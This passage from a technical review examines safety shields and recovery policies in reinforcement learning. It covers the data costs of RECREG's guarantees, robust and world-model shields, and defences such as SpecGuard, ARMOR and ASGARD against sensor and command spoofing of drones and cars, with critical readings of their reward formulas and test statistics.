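For the model-based mode, *RECREG* gives the number of times the learner must try each action in each state before the guarantee holds. Up to a constant factor, it is

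(H/ε′)² × |S| × ln(|A| |S| / δ).

Here ε′ is the allowed error in the estimated risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability that the estimates are worse than promised. For a small problem with a horizon of 10, an error of 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this gives

(10/0.01)² × 100 × ln(8,000) ≈ 9 × 10⁸.

To meet this bound, each of the 400 combinations of state and action needs about 900 million visits, or 360 billion in total. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need more than 1,100 years. At 2,600 steps a second, the highest speed *RECREG* reports for its small simulations, it would still take over four years. The experimental runs lasted only several minutes to several hours, so their good results don't come from meeting the bound.

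Even this example understates the number of visits needed for a useful guarantee. The theorem requires ε′ to be smaller than the risk allowed per step, so an ε′ of 0.01 means allowing a risk of more than 1% per step, which adds up to more than 1,000% over 1,000 steps. Limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps requires an ε′ below 0.00001, which increases the number of visits by a factor of at least a million.

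Confidence costs much less, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.000005 only doubles the number of visits.

Knowing something about the system can reduce this worst-case bound. The bound includes the factor |S| because any state might follow any other. If each action can lead only to five known neighbouring states, a factor of about 5 can replace the 100. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a similar list of possible next states, without their probabilities, and learns a model that it uses to build the shield.

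The bound on the number of visits applies to every action in every state, including unsafe ones such as driving at full speed towards a wall. A working shield would block the unsafe actions, so data on them would have to come from a simulator or from deliberately caused accidents.

### Before there are enough data

*RECREG*'s learned modes have no guarantee until the learner has made those visits. If an action has been tried 100 times without a failure, counting gives an estimated risk of zero, but an action with a true risk of 3% would also go 100 tries without a failure about one time in twenty.

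*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each unknown probability instead of a single estimate. The ranges are wide enough to contain all the true values with a chosen level of confidence. The shield assumes the worst values in these ranges and allows only policies that still stay within the risk budget. It would treat the action with 100 clean attempts as having a risk of about 3%.

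Safety then doesn't depend on the amount of data. With few samples, the ranges are wide and the shield blocks many actions. As samples increase, the ranges shrink and the task policy can take more actions. In the experiments, these shields kept the system safe and the return improved with more data, whereas existing shields based on single estimates could break the safety limit. The learner also doesn't have to try every dangerous action, since actions with little data stay blocked.

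The method still needs enough data to find one acceptable policy. If even the most cautious policy exceeds the risk budget under the worst values, no shield exists without more data. The data come from earlier runs or a simulator, and a simulator that differs from the real machine can produce narrow ranges around the wrong values.

### When neural networks replace the tables

Tables are impractical when the input is a camera image. For such tasks, *RECREG* uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policies on simulated experience. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures over 30 or 50 steps. In each one, the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. If more than 1% of these futures break the rule, the backup policy acts instead.

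The theorems carry over only if the world model is accurate enough, and nobody can count visits to every possible image. The settings are also too loose for a guarantee, because a risk of 1% per step adds up to 27,000% over the 27,000 steps of a full-length game. *RECREG*'s formula requires about 106,000 imagined futures to estimate the risk to the listed accuracy and confidence, 200 times as many as *RECREG* used. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't use a world model, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its backup critic is, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

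The first test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Under one rule, the submarine had to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. Under the other, it had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. AMBS is an earlier shield, also by Goodall and Belardinelli, that uses the same kind of world model. Violations are per 10,000 steps.

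| Method | Score, first rule | Violations | Score, 30-step rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without protection | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| *RECREG* | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| CPO | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

*RECREG* had the highest score under both rules and cut violations of the 30-step rule by 86% compared with the unprotected player. The first rule made less difference because it mostly describes good play. With only five runs per method, *RECREG*'s lead over AMBS could be due to chance, especially under the 30-step rule.

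*RECREG* showed no clear advantage over AMBS in three Safety Gym tasks either, in which a simulated robot drives to goals using camera images. It had slightly higher returns in all three but more violations in two. Compared with unprotected DreamerV3, it reduced violations from 56 to 5 per 1,000 steps in the easiest task and from 188 to 21 in the hardest, where the return also fell from 20.6 to 7.9.

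## How well do recovery policies work when sensors are under attack?

Every method described so far starts from the measured state of the system. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield allows for sensor noise of a known size, but an attacker can falsify a reading by much more than that, and in whichever direction does the most harm. For example, counterfeit GPS signals can shift a drone's measured position many metres from its real one.

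Suppose a false signal adds 15 metres to the braking car's measured distance. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from the obstacle, a crash is already certain, but the car appears to be 45 metres away, where recovery is still possible. The safety critic underestimates the risk, the switch triggers too late and the recovery policy brakes for the wrong distance. If it brakes just hard enough to stop within 45 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s; with full braking, it would hit at 10 m/s. A shield fails in the same way, because its proof applies to the state it receives as input.

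A slow attack is harder to notice than a sudden one. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMOR* that each small shift in a drone's apparent position can look safe while the shifts together lead the drone far off course.

### Defences that prevented crashes but broke rules

An early defence, from 2020, used software sensors, programs that calculate what each real sensor should be reading. If a real sensor's reading differed too much from the calculated value, the controller used the calculated value instead. The calculation relied on a linear model, which describes a drone poorly. The vehicle also went into a holding state until a person intervened. Dash, Li and colleagues tested this defence in *PID-Piper* (2021), and only 13% of missions reached their destination.

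Researchers traced part of the problem to the vehicle's ordinary controller, which corrects for the measured error between the target state and the current state. This works for wind and random noise, but under attack the controller keeps correcting for an error that isn't real. In one flight, false position errors of at most 0.2 metres made a drone's roll angle swing between −10 and +20 degrees when the drone should have stayed level.

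PID-Piper adds a second controller, a learned model that imitates the ordinary one in normal flight but reacts less to false readings. The second controller takes over when the two controllers' outputs differ by more than a threshold. In tests on six vehicles, three of them real, PID-Piper completed about 83% of missions under strong attacks, without crashes.

Another defence from 2020, *Learn-to-Recover*, used reinforcement learning to train a fallback, the fault-tolerant controller that prevented a crash in the earlier drone example but broke the altitude and geofence rules. In *SpecGuard*, Dash and colleagues ran 1,200 simulated missions with each of five earlier defences. Between 66.8% and 79.1% of the rule violations the attacker intended still happened, and at most 46% of missions succeeded.

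PID-Piper was one of the five, so its success rate fell from 83% in its own tests to 46% or less in these. The same laboratory ran both studies and defined success in nearly the same way. The newer missions were probably harder, since they included city streets and other places full of obstacles. Success rates in this field, including those reported for SpecGuard, therefore depend heavily on the choice of missions.

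### A graded reward for each rule

SpecGuard trains a recovery policy to obey the rules set in the autopilot software. Engineers translate each rule into temporal logic by hand. Each rule has its own reward, and the policy learns to maximise the sum of these rewards. The evaluation used 12 rules for drones, including staying more than 5 metres from obstacles, within 10 metres of the course and above 10 metres in altitude.

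For a distance d from the nearest obstacle, the reward is

- 2 / (1 + exp(−k(d − 5))) − 1, if d is below 5 metres
- 1, if d is above 5 metres.

For a deviation x from the planned course, it is

- 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − 10))), if x is below 10 metres
- 0, if x is above 10 metres.

The constant k sets the steepness. The table gives the rewards for k = 1, along with those for the altitude floor.

| Rule | Well within the rule | Just within | Just outside | Far outside |
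|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 m from obstacles | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.99 (touching) |
| Less than 10 m off course | 0.99 (5 m off) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (50 m off) |
| Above 10 m altitude | 0.99 (at 15 m) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (on the ground) |

Dash and colleagues describe the reward as changing smoothly between compliance and violation, but all three formulas jump at the threshold, by 1 for obstacles and by 0.5 for the others. The obstacle reward stays at 1 until the drone is too close. The other two are 0 outside the limit, so a drone that is 50 metres off course gets no reward for returning to 11 metres. The reward for reaching a waypoint is likewise 0 until the drone is within 5 metres of it. These terms measure how comfortably the drone obeys a rule, but not how close it is to repairing a violation.

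The paper's appendix repeats the obstacle and course formulas unchanged and adds the remaining reward formulas. Three of the added formulas reward the drone for breaking a limit. The drone must land at no more than 0.5 m/s, but the printed reward is positive only above that speed. The formulas for take-off speed and for the radius of a holding circle are also reversed. These are probably misprints, since the trained policy obeyed every rule when nobody was attacking it. The released code should show which formulas the training used.

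Dash and colleagues also state that the reward makes the most critical rule win when rules conflict. A plain sum can't ensure this. Suppose a drone has two options, with k = 1 throughout:

- It can pass 4.9 metres from a building, at an altitude of 15 metres and a speed of 8 m/s. This breaks the obstacle rule, which the paper counts as critical, and earns −0.05 + 0.99 + 0.95, or about 1.9.
- It can stay 6 metres from the building but drop to 9 metres and slow to 4 m/s. This breaks the altitude floor and the 5 m/s minimum speed, neither of which is critical, and earns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

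The sum is higher when the critical rule is broken. A weight on the obstacle reward would fix this. Breaking the obstacle rule loses at least 1 point, and the other 11 rules can contribute at most 1 point each, so with any weight above 11, the obstacle rule outweighs the others combined at every step.

Despite these flaws, training with the graded reward produced a much better policy than training with a pass-or-fail reward. Without attacks, policies trained on pass-or-fail rewards had a violation rate of about 25%, while those trained on graded rewards had no violations. Each version flew 500 simulated missions, so the true violation rate with the graded reward is very likely below 1%.

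### Training against a simulated attacker

SpecGuard's policy first learns to fly without attacks, under random wind and friction. It then trains against an attack agent, a second learning program that chooses which sensor to disturb, how strongly and for how long. The attack agent gains whatever the recovery policy loses. The algorithm improves one while holding the other fixed, then swaps, until neither improves much.

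The policy can't practise on every possible false reading during this kind of training, because a GPS error could be anything up to 50 metres in each direction, at any point in a flight. SpecGuard reduces the problem with state reconstruction, a method from the same group's earlier system, DeLorean. Dash's 2025 thesis, *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles*, presents DeLorean as the step between PID-Piper and SpecGuard.

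State reconstruction keeps a sliding record of recent states from before the attack. After a detector raises an alarm and a diagnosis program identifies the attacked sensor, the method uses a model of the vehicle's dynamics to predict the affected values from the last trusted state. It leaves the other sensors' values unchanged. If the GPS is under attack, for example, the drone can estimate its position from its last trusted position and its movement since then. In ten simulated missions, the mean squared error in position was 3.25 with this method, compared with 10.33 for a network that filters out noise and 18.91 for the autopilot's usual way of combining sensors.

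The estimate gets worse with time. An error of 0.2 m/s in the estimated speed puts the position off by 2 metres after ten seconds and by 12 metres after a minute, which is more than the 10 metres a drone may stray. The method also needs a detector that catches attacks quickly. If a slow attack goes unnoticed for longer than the record lasts, the "trusted" states are already false.

Removing either state reconstruction or the recovery policy from SpecGuard undid most of its benefit. With both parts, 13.5% of the intended violations happened. That rose to 60.4% with state reconstruction and the ordinary controller, and to 67.9% with a recovery policy trained without state reconstruction.

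### Taking over after an alarm or flying all the time

Dash and colleagues built two variants. In the reactive one, the recovery policy takes over after an alarm and hands control back when the detector reports that the attack has ended. In the proactive one, the learned policy replaces the ordinary controller for the whole flight. Each variant flew 2,400 simulated missions, with 400 attacks on each of six sensors.

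| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Training time until rewards levelled off | about 5 hours | about 20 hours |
| Violations under strong attacks | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Violations under slow, hidden attacks | 14.8% | 18.7% |

The reactive policy trained faster because it didn't also have to learn ordinary flight. It restored compliance about three times as fast, measured from detection. The later tests used only this variant.

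The violation rate here is the share of intended violations that happened. The paper's summary says that SpecGuard prevented 87.5% of intended violations, but the results above correspond to 86.5% for strong attacks and 85.2% for hidden ones.

SpecGuard recovered 92.1% of 1,200 missions under strong attacks and 90.4% of another 1,200 under hidden ones. A mission counted as recovered if the vehicle came within 5 metres of its final waypoint without crashing or stalling. There were no collisions, even in the missions that failed. In two of those, the vehicle kept a safe distance from obstacles around the target and ended 7 and 8.2 metres from the target.

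Under this definition, a vehicle can break its rules and still count as recovered. If each mission had one intended violation, 13.5% of missions broke a rule but only 7.9% failed, so at least 5.6% broke a rule and still counted as recovered. SpecGuard's designers found the same problem on a much larger scale in earlier defences.

They also report no violations of the three critical rules, which cover collisions, the operating boundary and the geofence. The paper lists "avoid collisions" and "maintain distance from obstacle" as separate rules but gives them the same formula, a distance of more than 5 metres. When a policy trained in suburbs flew among high-rise buildings, it sometimes passed too close to them. The paper counts this only against the distance rule, so the collision rule seems to have covered only actual collisions.

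### The tests on real vehicles

The group also ran 20 missions on a real drone and 20 on a real rover, half with strong attacks and half with hidden ones. The drone completed 90% of its missions and the rover all of them. Violation rates were 10% for the drone and 5% for the rover, and missions took about 6% to 7% longer than without an attack. SpecGuard raised the processor load by 15.3% on the drone and 13.7% on the rover.

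These results agree with the simulations but are much less certain. With 18 successes in 20 missions, the drone's true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The researchers also simulated the attacks by adding false values in the software that passes sensor readings to the controller. This method is common in the field, but it leaves out any other effects a real attack signal might have on the hardware.

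SpecGuard's results rest on three assumptions:

- The attacker disturbs only one sensor at a time. In 600 simulated missions with false GPS and gyroscope readings together, the violation rate rose to 24%.
- A separate detector notices the attack, and a diagnosis program finds the right sensor. The evaluation used existing programs for both and didn't measure their accuracy again.
- Nobody has tampered with the training or with the software on the vehicle.

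### *ARMOR*: learning what an attack looks like

ARMOR, from the same laboratory, uses a single policy to fly the drone throughout, with no alarm and no switch. A network called an encoder turns the sensor readings into a short list of numbers meant to describe the drone's real situation, and the policy acts on those numbers instead of the readings themselves.

Training has two stages. In the first, a "teacher" encoder receives the drone's physical state and details that only a simulator can provide, namely which sensor is under attack, how large the attack is and how long it lasts. The flight policy learns from the teacher's output. In the second, a "student" encoder learns to produce the same output, and to make the policy choose the same actions, using only a recent history of the drone's measured states. Only the student and the policy go on the drone.

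The student can succeed because false readings often contradict those from other sensors. If the GPS position jumps sideways but the accelerometer recorded no sideways push, the GPS is probably wrong. The student needs a history of readings because a single reading would not reveal this.

In simulation, Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against an attacker that also learns. The table shows the share of missions that ended within 5 metres of the goal.

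| Attacks in training | Attack in the test | ARMOR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | one of five sensors (average) | 87% | 83% |
| GPS only | gyroscope | 60% | 0% |
| GPS only | gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 0% |
| Gyroscope only | GPS | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope only | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 5% |

Against familiar attacks, neither ARMOR nor adversarial training had any crashes. ARMOR's lead there is small and could be due to chance, since the paper doesn't give the number of test missions. ARMOR trained in about half as many steps, but its main advantage was against unfamiliar attacks, where it crashed in at most 10% of missions, compared with 60% to 80% for adversarial training. A third method, which relies on the same false sensor readings to switch between a learned policy and a simple stabilising controller, averaged only 42% against the familiar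 attacks.

ARMOR's reward covers reaching the goal, staying level and moving smoothly. It has no terms for geofences or altitude limits, so the results don't show whether the drone stayed within such limits. In this report's terms, ARMOR is a task policy that resists attacks, not a recovery policy.

### Is the switch worth having?

No published test compares SpecGuard and ARMOR directly, and their success rates come from different simulators and missions. The advantage of a switch is that the ordinary controller, which engineers know and trust, keeps flying the drone when nothing is wrong. False alarms also seem to do little harm. In the attack-free tests, Dash and colleagues triggered false alarms to put the reactive policy in control, and it broke no rules.

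A late alarm is more serious, as *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows for adaptive cruise control. *TRACER* starts recovery when a car's readings imply an abnormal response to the car ahead. It calculates how strongly the cruise control's acceleration should react to small changes in gap, speed and relative speed, and triggers recovery when any of these sensitivities falls outside its range recorded in normal driving. A network then estimates the true state from recent readings, and a learned policy chooses the car's next speed.

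The trigger detected all 60 simulated attacks on a ring road, ten of each of six types. Detection took less than a tenth of a second for five types, but it averaged 8.7 seconds for the sixth, which froze the car's speed reading. A car at 20 m/s travels 174 metres in that time. The delay is probably less dangerous in steady traffic, where the frozen reading stays nearly correct, but it would matter if the car ahead braked suddenly.

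Once triggered, recovery kept the gap to the car ahead within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its attack-free value on average. However, the calculation assumes the leading car's true speed is known, and some of the attacks falsify that information.

ARMOR avoids this delay because it has no trigger, but it has to interpret every reading correctly, and operators get no alert during an attack. It seems possible to combine the two approaches, using an encoder like ARMOR's to supply the state and a recovery policy like SpecGuard's to enforce the rules. Dash and colleagues list constraint satisfaction under attack as future work for ARMOR.

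### Finding the false sensor

Many defences assume that something else will detect the attack. *MDRC* (2026), which restores corrupted sensor data for traffic lights, and SpecGuard both leave detection to a separate module. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) instead use an imperfect detector to work out which sensors to distrust.

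The method tracks the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates it after every alarm. Suppose a sensor has a 10% chance of being under attack, and the detector raises an alarm 70% of the time during an attack and 5% of the time otherwise. After one alarm, the probability is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.045), or about 61%. This is not certain enough to justify switching off a sensor the system may need, so the controller can run a test. It chooses an action that is safe whether or not the sensor is under attack, and for which the next reading should differ as much as possible between the two cases.

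The test system was a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. Some scenarios attacked two or all three sensors, with the attacks partly overlapping. In 50 runs of each scenario, some comparison methods kept the pole up through a half-second attack, but all of them dropped it every time under longer attacks. One comparison method ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied only on predictions, which drifted until the pole fell. The new method failed far less often because it kept using the sensors it still classed as reliable. Small errors topple a balanced pole faster than they destabilize a hovering drone, but the result supports replacing only the false readings, as SpecGuard's state reconstruction does.

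### When the commands are false

An attacker who gets into the vehicle's software can change the policy's commands on their way to the motors without touching the sensors. Even a perfect estimate of the state does not protect against this. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) retrained ARMOR for such attacks in simulation. The retrained ARMOR completed about 50% of missions when one of four commands was false and none when all four were.

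ASGARD places a small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor compares each command with the drone's recent behaviour and passes on a corrected version. It learns in the same two stages as ARMOR, first with knowledge of the attack and then without. When one command was false, the drone completed 95% of missions without a crash. When all four were false, it completed 67% and crashed in 10%.

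Training on one type of false command still gave success rates of 74% to 77% on the other three types, compared with 31% to 49% for ARMOR. But the monitor has to be the last step before the motors. Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that this placement shortens the time in which an attacker can change a command, but an attacker who changes the monitor's output would still get past it.
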